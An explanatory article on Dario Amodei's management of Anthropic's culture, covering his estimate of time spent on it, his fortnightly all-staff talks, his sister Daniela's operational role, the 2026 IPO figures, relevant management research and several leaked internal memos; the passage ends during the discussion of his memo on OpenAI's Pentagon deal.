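# How Dario Amodei manages Anthropic's culture as the company grows

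## What Amodei said and the company he was describing

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. In February 2026 he estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture. His best-known methods are an hour-long talk to all staff every two weeks, which employees call a "Dario Vision Quest", and frank written messages in between. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees when he gave the estimate and more than 5,000 when it went public in November 2026.

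### Out of OpenAI

Amodei, who is 43, was at OpenAI while it built the first GPT models, the text-predicting systems that led to ChatGPT. In 2017 he wrote a document arguing that clever methods matter little in AI compared with a few inputs, chiefly computing power, data and training time. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 13 February 2026, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he still holds that view. He also gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". That belief gives him reason to care a great deal about who runs the company building it.

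That seems to explain most of the departure. Former employees told Fortune magazine for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took AI safety too lightly and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. AI safety here means the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm through accident or misuse. Some of the former employees also said that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had clashed personally. These are recollections from five years later, and mostly anonymous, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the departure was about principle and how much was about personal conflict.

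The other five founders were Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. They have said that none of them set out to start a company and that they first had a non-profit safety organisation in mind, according to *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, as Nolan reports, and most of its early employees came from the small world of people already worried about AI risk. So the first staff already shared much of their outlook when they joined.

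Anthropic now sells Claude as a chatbot, as a programming tool (Claude Code), and as a service that businesses build into their software. Most of its revenue comes from businesses. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of revenue came from usage charges and the rest from subscriptions. Revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

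Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company and its risks to investors, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. In plainer terms, Anthropic's mission is to help the world come safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Amodei mentions this mission constantly when he talks about culture.

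### The remark and its afterlife

Patel's last question in the interview was how a chief executive finds the time to write fifty-page memos every few months. Amodei answered that he had written the latest one over the winter break, then brought up culture himself, saying "I probably spend a third, maybe 40%, of my time" making sure it is good. With 2,500 people in the company, he said, he could no longer follow every detail of how it trained models and launched products, but keeping those people on the same side was "very leveraged", meaning that an hour spent on it has a large effect.

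The number is a guess Amodei made in conversation, qualified with "probably" and "maybe", and he did not say which activities he was counting. If he works sixty hours a week, a third to 40% of his time is 40 to 48 hours every two weeks, and the talk to all staff takes up one of them. He also prepares a three- or four-page document for each talk, posts often on the company's internal messaging system, and answers worries raised in staff surveys. These activities seem unlikely to add up to 40 hours. Presumably he also counts a good deal of hiring and many conversations with other leaders, which is reasonable, but a stricter count could produce a much smaller share.

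Fortune first ran the story in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez updated it on 7 June 2026 in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time* and again on 17 October in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Both updates credit the podcast and date it to February, but a reader who saw only the October headline could easily think Amodei was describing how he spent his time just before a stock-market listing. By then the quotation was eight months old, and the company had more than doubled in size since he said it.

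The retelling also made the claim stronger. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei spends "almost half" his time on culture, which overstates his range of 33% to 40%. The articles present culture as the most important thing he does each day, and the June headline has him calling it the only thing that will win the AI race. He made more modest claims to Patel, calling culture one high-leverage use of his time and saying that a staff who agree about the mission are more likely to accomplish it.

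### How many people

Fortune put Anthropic's staff at 2,500 in June and 3,500 in October, but both figures were probably out of date when printed. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed about 5,300 employees as of 30 September 2026, as reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Fortune's October figure was therefore about a third too low, though the prospectus figure only became public nine days after the article appeared.

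If the staff grew steadily between the podcast and the end of September, it passed 3,500 in May and was about 3,600 to 3,900 in early June. The June figure of 2,500 seems to repeat Amodei's number from February.

Anthropic's headcount is less well documented for the early years. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the staff grew from 85 to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. 梁 gives 178 for 2023, without a specific date. Both could be right if 178 is a mid-year count or an average for the year.

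| Date | People | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 founders | Nolan |
| Start of 2023 (apparently) | 85 | Pasricha |
| Later the same year | 300 | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | Amodei, speaking to Patel |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | The prospectus, as Cameron reports it |

Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, the company grew to 5.6 times its size. More than half of the 5,300 people counted that September, at least 2,800, had joined after Amodei made his remark, and fewer than one in five could have been there at the end of 2024.

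### The listing

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The basic offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price.

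Press reports of Anthropic's value differ because they count its shares differently. The stock closed its first day at $97.17. At that price, Cameron valued the company at $1.27 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), put the value at $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that people have a right to but do not yet own, such as employees' stock options. But employees' options and other awards come to about 2.9 billion shares, which would explain only part of the difference.

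Mixing the two counts produces drops in value that never happened. Cameron reports that the company's value passed $2 trillion in early trading and fell to $1.27 trillion by the close, a loss of more than a third. The shares fell 13% from their opening price of $111.50 to the close. Nolan, writing on 28 November, reports a fall from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion, which probably also mixes the two counts.

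On the smaller share count, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price and $1.27 trillion after a day's trading. By 3 December the shares had reached $118.86 and the company's value $1.57 trillion, according to the Chinese business paper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). The next morning the shares hit a new high of $124.17, then dropped quickly to $114.44, according to the same paper's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At that lower price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. The "$2 trillion" in Fortune's October headline was a forecast. On the larger share count, Anthropic is worth $2 trillion at about $111 a share, a price the shares passed briefly on the first day and were above again on 3 and 4 December. On the smaller count, it was worth about $1.6 trillion even at the record price of $124.17.

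### What "culture" means

Amodei did not define "culture", and people use the word loosely. The usual definition in the study of organisations comes from Edgar Schein, a psychologist who taught management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published *Organizational Culture and Leadership* in 1985. Schein defined a group's culture as the basic assumptions its members came to share while learning to cope with the world outside and hold together as a group. These assumptions worked well enough that members take them to be true and teach them to newcomers as the right way to see, think and feel about such problems.

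A group learns its culture by finding that a way of acting succeeds, so a leader cannot simply announce it. The group also passes that culture on to new members, so a belief that the founders hold but new recruits don't share is no longer part of the whole company's culture.

Schein divided an organization's culture into three layers. The surface layer consists of things a visitor could notice, such as a fortnightly talk or the way people argue in meetings. The middle layer consists of the values that members profess. The deepest layer consists of assumptions that members no longer think to question, and Schein held that these explain most of what people do.

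Culture is distinct from stated values and morale, though both are often called culture. Stated values are what a company professes, such as the public purpose in Anthropic's prospectus. A company can profess something in good faith while its staff act on quite different assumptions. Morale is how people feel about working there, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to shared belief, such as a large jump in the value of employees' shares.

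Formal rules are different because someone can rewrite them on a given day. An important example at Anthropic is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safety measures its models require as they grow more capable. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic loosened the policy earlier in 2026. Its employees did not all drop their existing assumptions about safety as soon as the policy changed.

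Amodei's answer combines several of these. He is talking about morale when he says he wants Anthropic to be a good place where people like working, and about stated values when he says that leaders, and he above all, have to make clear what the company stands for. He comes closest to Schein when he says that everyone at Anthropic "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". This faith is an assumption about colleagues that people learn from experience, act on without checking, and can lose.

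Trust in other people's motives is also the hardest of the three to verify. A survey can show whether employees enjoy their jobs, and anyone can read a mission statement, but trust shows mainly in what employees do when they would benefit from doing something else. Amodei told Patel that the company had done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of keeping that trust. He is hardly a neutral judge, and three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. By the end of September, more than half the staff had been in the job for less than eight months, so the people still learning the company's assumptions outnumbered those who could teach them.

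## Culture as the chief executive's main job

Amodei justifies the time he spends on culture with an argument about leverage. He didn't set it out formally when he spoke to Patel, but it comes to roughly this:

- Anthropic has too many people for him to follow every model and product closely.
- Whether those people cooperate or fight affects everything they make.
- What he tells them about the company's purpose affects their cooperation more than anything another person there could say.
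- So an hour he spends on culture achieves more than an hour he spends on one product.

Anthropic's size does make it harder for Amodei to follow everything the company does. He says he still gets involved in the details as much as he can, and he worries that someone will one day give him half a page and two minutes to choose between A and B, and that this will turn out to be the most consequential decision of all. Anthropic's models also make the company harder to follow, because they write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. The company warned investors that it could lose sight of its own operations as a result, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. But a chief executive can still follow a few things closely, and because Anthropic sells one family of models, a good decision about the next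 Claude affects nearly everything the company does.

Amodei's view that cooperation matters is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it. He says that people at some other AI companies fight and backstab each other, without naming the companies. Economic theory suggests why agreement might help. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2010 paper by the economist Eric Van den Steen on organisations whose members share beliefs. In his theory, such people delegate more, check up on each other less, coordinate faster and put less effort into lobbying for their own advantage. The theory doesn't show how large the benefit is at a real company.

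Amodei's claim about his own voice seems the most doubtful. He speaks to everyone directly because a message loses a lot when managers pass it down "six levels deep". That is a good reason to give the talks, but speech is only one of the ways a leader shapes a culture. *How CEOs Manage Time*, a 2018 study by the Harvard Business School professors Porter and Nohria, also mentions setting an example, rewarding people who behave well and acting against those who don't. It adds that hiring, promotions and firings show staff what the company really values. An employee who hears a talk about teamwork and then sees a backstabber get promoted will probably conclude that the company doesn't value teamwork.

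Even if all of this holds, the conclusion depends on how much time the culture work takes. The fortnightly talk uses an hour of Amodei's time and an hour of each attendee's. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that is one hour in 80, so the talk has to make its listeners a little over 1% more productive to make up for the lost time. This is a low bar, because saving one person from wasting an eight-hour day makes up for the hour that eight people spend attending.

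But the same calculation doesn't justify 20 hours a week. The first hour on culture reaches the whole company, while the twentieth may be spent on a conversation with one unhappy manager, and an hour on the next model could easily be worth more. Amodei's argument shows that a chief executive should spend some time on culture, but not how much.

### What Daniela Amodei does

Amodei can work this way because his sister Daniela does much of what a chief executive normally does. He told Patel that she "runs the company day to day". Fore reported in *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (June 2026) that only the chief of staff reports to Dario, and every other senior leader reports to Daniela, Anthropic's president. The average chief executive has about ten direct reports. Dario had told Bloomberg that the arrangement was "incredibly freeing". Emily Chang, who interviewed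 the siblings for Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), introduced him as the visionary and her as the operator.

Porter and Nohria's averages give a rough idea of how much time this frees. The chief executives they followed worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 70% of that time on people inside the company. At least one direct report was present for 46% of this inside time, or about 20 hours a week, which is close to what Amodei says he spends on culture. He must still see many of the same senior people, so he doesn't save all 20 hours, but he presumably avoids many of the appraisals, approvals and quarrels that come with managing them.

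Amodei insists that he does no less work than other chief executives. His example was the dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. Negotiations like these can take up much of a chief executive's week and would be hard to delegate.

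Daniela is therefore responsible for a large part of the culture, even though the headlines credit Dario. She manages the team leaders, so she probably has the most influence over which of them get more staff and responsibility, how they settle disputes, and what happens to one who gets good results by undermining a colleague. According to Schein, people learn a culture by seeing which behavior succeeds, and at Anthropic much of that learning must happen in the parts of the company she runs. Dario explains what the company is for and answers people's doubts about it, but his talks would soon lose their effect if her managers rewarded behavior that didn't match them.

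### What the 40% might include

Amodei's estimate of the time he spends on culture, which he made from memory, comes to 20 to 24 hours in a 60-hour week. He gave it when Patel asked about memo-writing, which he said he thinks about "in a broader way", so he may well have included the time he spends writing memos. That would stretch the meaning of "culture", since he also told Patel that the memos are one way he tries to make the outside world understand how fast AI is moving.

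People are often wrong about where their time goes, so Porter and Nohria launched a study in 2006 that didn't rely on memory. They followed 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each. An assistant logged what each executive was doing in 15-minute blocks, around the clock, and regularly checked the record with the executive. The logs covered nearly 60,000 hours. Most of the executives were surprised to learn that they spent only 3% of their working time on investors, and dismayed that they spent just 3% on customers. Tom Gentile, who ran the aviation supplier Spirit AeroSystems, hadn't known that he spent far less time alone with his direct reports than his peers did.

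The World Economic Forum (2018) published the study's breakdown of working time by activity. The hours in the table are for the average week of 62.5 hours.

| Activity | Share of working time | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of departments and business units | 25% | 15.6 |
| People and relationships | 25% | 15.6 |
| Strategy | 21% | 13.1 |
| Organisation and culture | 16% | 10.0 |
| Operating plans | 4% | 2.5 |
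| Mergers and acquisitions | 4% | 2.5 |
| Professional development | 3% | 1.9 |
| Crises | 1% | 0.6 |

Amodei appears to spend at least twice as much time on culture as these executives did, and the gap could be wider, because their 16% also includes work on the company's structure, such as reorganisations. His share would be unusual even in this varied group. For organisation and culture, Porter and Nohria report a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far individuals differ from the average) of 0.54 times the average, or nearly nine percentage points. Amodei's range is two to almost three standard deviations above the average.

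Amodei may also have been counting hiring and conversations with other leaders. Porter and Nohria put developing leaders and building relationships in a separate category, "people and relationships". Adding that category to organisation and culture gives 41%, slightly more than the top of Amodei's range. So he might be spending more than twice as much time on culture as his peers, or about as much as they do on a broader definition. Only a diary of his time could show which is true, and he hasn't published one.

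The 27 executives are also an imperfect comparison for Amodei. All of them had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives of large companies, and their companies averaged $13.1 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but it is only five years old and its staff has been doubling within months. A chief executive in that position has more newcomers to win over than one who has just taken over an established company, so some extra time on culture is to be expected.

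### Whether it improves results

Porter and Nohria describe how 27 chief executives spend their time, but that is too few people to show which habits help a company. Bandiera and colleagues studied 1,114 chief executives at manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers phoned each executive or their assistant every day for a week and recorded what each activity was, how long it lasted, whether it was planned, how many people took part and which departments they came from.

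An algorithm then looked for activities that tended to occur together and found two contrasting ways of working. The economists called one "manager". It involves more plant visits, more one-to-one meetings, and more time with production staff and suppliers. The other, "leader", involves more time with top executives and more meetings that bring several departments together. Most people mix the two, so each executive gets a score θ between 0 (pure manager) and 1 (pure leader). The model gives the probability that an executive does some activity *a* as

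(1 − θ) × M(*a*) + θ × L(*a*),

where M(*a*) and L(*a*) are the probabilities that a pure manager and a pure leader would do it. The average score was 0.36.

Firms whose chief executives scored one standard deviation higher had 7% more sales, after allowing for labour, capital and other standard characteristics. The timing counts against the explanation that successful firms simply attract leaders. Firms that appointed leaders hadn't been performing better beforehand, and their productivity rose gradually afterwards, with the difference appearing after about three years.

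This gives Amodei some support. The economists took their labels from the management scholar John Kotter, who sees leadership as getting many people to believe in a shared future and act on it. That is close to what Amodei says he is doing. Leader behaviour was also more common in larger firms, listed firms and industries that spend heavily on research, and Anthropic has fitted all three categories since its shares began trading in November 2026.

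But the diaries had no category for culture, so nobody can credit culture with the 7%. Leaders differed most from managers in the time they spent with other top executives, which was 34 times as likely in the pure leader pattern. At Anthropic those executives report to Daniela, so she may fit the economists' description of a leader better than Dario does. Bandiera and colleagues also warn against telling every chief executive to behave like a leader. They estimate that most firms run by managers do just as well, and that the losses come from the 17% of firms whose chief executive is the wrong type for their needs. They also couldn't separate what the executives did from personal qualities such as charisma, so a less persuasive chief executive who copied Dario's calendar might get much worse results.

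### Jensen Huang's alternative

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, does almost the opposite. He has roughly 60 direct reports, which Fore describes as one of the highest numbers among the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies. Meeting each of them alone for an hour a week would take about 60 hours, so he mostly meets them in large groups. Huang told Fortune in 2024 that executives should learn from the feedback he gives their peers and from watching him work through a problem.

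Nvidia had 42,000 employees at the end of 2025, when Anthropic had 2,300, so size alone doesn't force a chief executive to withdraw from detail. Eric Lee, who teaches management at Texas A&M University, told Fore that the difference comes from complexity. He guessed that Anthropic has fewer roles, levels and areas of expertise at the top, so it can manage with one direct report while Nvidia needs many. He may be right, but his explanation fits poorly with Amodei's argument, because a simpler company should be easier for its chief executive to follow.

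Huang's method also suggests that a chief executive doesn't always have to choose between an hour on culture and an hour on a product. When he takes apart a bad plan in front of dozens of executives, they learn about both the plan and how Nvidia expects them to think. Schein would probably consider this a strong way to teach culture, since the lesson is tied to a real decision. Amodei's talks explain decisions to far more people, but most of those people don't see him make the decisions.

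Management experts told Fore that having many direct reports speeds up communication and keeps a leader close to the business, but can overwhelm the leader and look like micromanagement. Having few leaves more time for strategy and outside relationships, but the leader has to trust the people who do the managing. For Amodei, that mostly means trusting his sister Daniela, whom he has known all her life. Few chief executives have that advantage, and other companies can't easily copy it.

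He also gives up a source of information, because executives who report to the boss bring bad news as part of the job. Amodei has to get it from Daniela, staff surveys, the company's messaging system and the questions people ask after his talks. Porter and Nohria warn that chief executives can become isolated. The ones they followed spent only about 6% of their time with people inside the company on ordinary employees, under three hours a week. Amodei may well do better than that, but reading what employees are willing to write in front of their colleagues is a poor substitute for hearing from them in private.

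### Dependence on one person

If Amodei's voice does more than anyone else's to hold Anthropic together, the company is vulnerable whenever he is absent or mistaken, or if people stop believing him. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists his reputation among the risks to the business. Some investors complain that he won't listen even to experienced technology leaders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information.

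Legal control of the company is less concentrated. Anthropic said in its prospectus that, just before completing its IPO, it would issue a special share to a company the seven co-founders own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Daniela chairs the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to stay in charge indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left.

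These arrangements determine who would appoint the next chief executive, but they can't ensure that 5,300 employees would believe that person. Employees who trust Amodei do so because of what they have seen him say and do over months or years. A successor would have to earn that trust from the beginning, probably at a difficult moment. Daniela would be the obvious person to steady the company, since its senior leaders already report to her, but she would then be doing two full-time jobs.

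Amodei would probably reply that he doesn't shape the culture alone. He told Patel that it also comes from Daniela, the other co-founders, the people they hire and the environment they try to create. All seven founders were still with the company when it filed to go public, so newcomers can learn its assumptions from several people who were there at the start. Spending so much of his time on culture is also easier to defend while the staff is growing this fast, because most of the people he talks to haven't heard the explanations before.

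That defence gets weaker as hiring slows. A culture in Schein's sense should depend less and less on its founder, because experienced members teach it to new ones without being told to. If Amodei still has to spend 40% of his time on culture a few years after growth levels off, Anthropic will have a staff that trusts him, which is valuable, but the company would lose that trust if he left.

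## Speaking plainly to the whole staff

Amodei tries to earn his employees' trust mainly by addressing all of them at once, in a talk every two weeks and in a channel on Slack, the messaging software Anthropic uses internally.

He told Patel that in each talk he goes through three or four topics from his prepared document. They are usually a mix of events inside Anthropic, the models it is training, its products, the rest of the AI industry, and world politics as it relates to AI. He tells people what he thinks and what the other leaders think, and he takes questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or online.

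Amodei didn't choose the name "Dario Vision Quest". A vision quest is a rite in some Native American cultures in which a person goes off alone to fast and seek guidance from spirits. He fought the name because it made him sound as if he "was going off and smoking peyote", but it stuck.

凤凰网 describes the talks a little differently, reporting a sprawling document and long discussions of AI, politics, war and human society. It also reports that Amodei had Anthropic's economists model how the "singularity", roughly the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow, would affect American output and unemployment. One employee said the subject is always on Amodei's mind.

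Between talks, Amodei writes and comments in his Slack channel, often about something he has noticed at the company or a question someone has asked. His written responses to staff surveys also help people who had a worry but never mentioned it, and they give employees a record to hold him to later.

Amodei used to be much more careful about what he put in writing. When he worked at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, then printed them and handed them to colleagues. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. Some of that caution was about technical findings he thought dangerous to spread, rather than frank opinions about the company. Still, he clearly knew the risk of leaks when he began posting his thoughts for thousands of people to read.

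### Going around the managers

A message could lose much of its content as it passes through the six levels of managers that Amodei mentioned. In a hypothetical case where each manager passes on 90% of what matters, only 53% is left after six levels (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If each passes on 80%, about a quarter is left.

Six levels is probably an exaggeration, or the longest chain in the company. If every manager had seven direct reports, four levels would cover about 2,800 people, more than Anthropic employed when he said it. If each level passed on 90% of the message, about two-thirds would reach the lowest level. But managers are more likely to drop the awkward parts, such as doubts about a plan or an admission that something went wrong, and those are the parts Amodei most wants people to hear.

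When Amodei talks to the whole staff, each listener also knows that everyone else heard the same thing. An engineer who thinks a manager is ignoring the company's priorities can point to what Amodei said, and the manager can't easily claim that the leadership wants something else. Private conversations passed down through managers don't give the engineer that protection, even when every manager is honest.

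The talk can't replace all of a manager's work. After an hour about export controls and the next model, someone in payroll still needs to know what, if anything, to do differently. And managers who hear important news at the same time as their teams have had no time to prepare for questions. So the talk works much better for explaining purposes and reasons than for giving instructions.

### Corpo speak

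Amodei uses "corpo speak" to mean the guarded, defensive language that companies use in public. He told Patel that such language is often necessary because the world is large and many people are "interpreting things in bad faith". He thinks he can do without it inside Anthropic because the company tries to hire people it trusts. With a staff like that, he said, a leader can be "entirely unfiltered". He hopes to gain "a reputation of telling the company the truth".

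Candour probably makes a chief executive easier to believe. Employees learn little from hearing that everything is going well, because most chief executives would say so regardless. They learn more from an admission that hurts the speaker. They also have more reason to believe a leader's good news if earlier bad news proved accurate, and about 26 talks a year give them many chances to compare what they heard with what happened.

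The argument depends on the staff being trustworthy, and Amodei seems to have become less sure that they are. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relays a report by the news site Axios that Amodei worries new hires are joining for the money. The report relies on one unnamed source, and the insult in the headline is Landymore's joke, not something Amodei said.

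Even if the report is right, people who come for the money aren't necessarily bad at keeping secrets. If an embarrassing leak would lower the value of their shares, they have a strong reason to keep quiet. An employee who joined to protect humanity, on the other hand, might decide that the public needs to know what the company is doing. Amodei talks about trust as though it were one quality, but believing in the mission can conflict with keeping a confidence.

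### How this differs from radical transparency

Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Dalio encourages employees to give honest feedback to anyone, including senior people, and argues that this raises the company's standards. Some critics reply that it could make employees less open.

The resemblance is fairly superficial. Under Dalio's method, people at every level should criticise one another, so a junior analyst should be able to tell a senior partner that he handled a meeting badly. Amodei describes candour that comes mostly from the top. His employees ask questions, answer surveys and, by his account, debate how best to accomplish the mission. But he hasn't said that he expects them to criticise him, or one another, in front of the company.

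Amodei's version is easier on the staff because nobody has to fear being reprimanded in public by a colleague. It also does less to correct Amodei, who can tell five thousand people exactly what he thinks without learning that many of them believe he is wrong. If the talks produce conformity, they might even make employees less willing to tell him.

### Research on empty business language

Shane Littrell, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, studies how people at work respond to what he calls corporate bullshit. He defined bullshit for Fortune (2026) as "dubious information that is misleadingly impressive, important, informative, or otherwise engaging". Ordinary jargon is different because it means something to the people who use it.

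Littrell ran four studies with 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*). In the first, people rated the "business savvy" of a series of statements from one to five. Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*, a summary by a software engineer, says that an algorithm assembled ten of the statements from buzzwords and that the other ten were real quotations from leaders of Fortune 500 companies. Littrell excluded six statements because the participants' ratings hardly distinguished the real ones from the generated ones.

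He used these answers to build the Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale. People who score high on it find meaningless business statements impressive. In the second study, high scorers did worse on tests of reasoning and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and were more likely to use misleading language to impress others.

In the last two studies, participants read descriptions of workplace situations and judged how best to respond. Littrell compared several possible predictors of how well they did, including job satisfaction, trust in their supervisor and how inspiring they found that supervisor as a leader. According to Insurance Business' *‘Corporate Bull----’*, only receptivity to corporate bullshit significantly predicted performance, and more receptive participants did worse. He found much the same with a shorter version of the scale and a better-educated group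 of workers.

This is decent evidence that people who admire empty talk tend to have poorer judgement. It isn't evidence that listening to empty talk makes anyone's judgement worse, because Littrell didn't expose some workers to jargon and not others. He thinks it can do harm by obscuring goals, feedback and decisions. He also told Cohen (2026), a reporter for HR Brew, that jargon-heavy companies may attract candidates who are receptive to jargon, and so end up with more and more of it. If so, speaking plainly would help Anthropic recruit people who think clearly, but nobody seems to have tested this. An earlier team, which developed a questionnaire on how much bullshit employees notice at work, suspected that bullshit causes frustration and careless decisions, but PsyPost reports that they hadn't investigated those effects either.

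Littrell's subject also overlaps only partly with Amodei's. Corpo speak in Amodei's sense is defensive, and a defensive sentence can be clear. "We don't comment on negotiations" contains no buzzwords and misleads nobody, but it gives employees no information. The studies provide little evidence about what happens when a leader stops using such sentences.

In this research, the people most receptive to corporate bullshit were also more likely to find mission statements inspiring and to see their bosses as charismatic. That should make Amodei's admirers more careful, because an employee who leaves a talk feeling inspired may have heard something true and important or may simply be easy to inspire. As a better check, Littrell suggests trying to restate the message as a concrete claim and asking what evidence would support it. Outsiders can do this with three of Amodei's internal messages whose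 contents have become public.

### The 2022 memo on catastrophe

In 2022, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that he saw "a 20 to 30 percent chance" that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He added that truly capable AI "seems more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons". The Washington Post found the memo in court records and reported on it in November 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Post's article at length.

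The memo easily passes Littrell's check. It gives the probability of a specific outcome, so a reader can disagree with it.

It also lets readers compare what Amodei told his staff with what he tells the public. He has put the chance that AI turns out very badly at 25%, as 凤凰网 notes, which is the middle of the range in the memo. The two estimates don't describe exactly the same event, since things could go very badly without permanently stunting humanity, but they are close enough to suggest that he told a small staff in 2022 much the same thing he has told the public. That counts against the common suspicions that he exaggerates the danger in public to make his product sound powerful or plays it down to reassure customers.

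His tone does change with the audience. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a public essay about the dangers of AI, he asks people to discuss risks carefully and avoid "doomerism", meaning thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. A comparison with nuclear weapons would need more explanation there than it did in a memo to colleagues. But he doesn't seem to use much corpo speak about AI risk anywhere. 凤凰网 reports that when a director suggested in 2026 that Anthropic improve its image by advertising the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the issue was too close to a matter of human survival.

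### The 2025 message on Gulf money

Amodei's message on Gulf investment is probably the best example of what he means by candour. In July 2025 he told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* gives the main passages.

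He reasoned that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to that money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep its models as good as its rivals'. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so he was proposing to take money from governments of the kind he had warned about. He called this "a real downside" and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

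Amodei named the governments involved and the problem he saw, and he explained why he would go ahead anyway, which gave employees who disagreed something definite to argue with. A more typical chief executive might have announced only that the company was diversifying its investor base. That would have been true, but employees would have had to work out for themselves which governments were involved and whether their boss saw a problem.

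The warning Amodei gave employees in his July 2025 message proved accurate. That September, Qatar's state investment fund joined a $13 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic called the fund a "significant" investor, and described Middle Eastern state funds as a source of money the company had previously ignored. In 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, backed a $65 billion round and added to its existing stake, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

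The leak itself seems to have done Anthropic fairly little harm. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal, and no company wants the phrase "enrich dictators" in the news. But the Qatari investment went ahead within about six weeks, and critics would have noticed the reversal anyway once the investors' names came out. Most of the message was a defensible argument that Amodei could have published himself with some changes of wording.

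### The 2026 message on OpenAI and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a message he could not have published. Within a few hours that day, President Trump announced the ban on Anthropic's products, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei responded with a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The memo apparently went out over Slack (Fortune, 2026).

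He wrote that OpenAI's approach to the deal was "safety theater" and that Altman's public statements were "straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons", and accused Altman of giving Trump "dictator-style praise". Someone leaked the memo to The Information, and it became public on 4 March.

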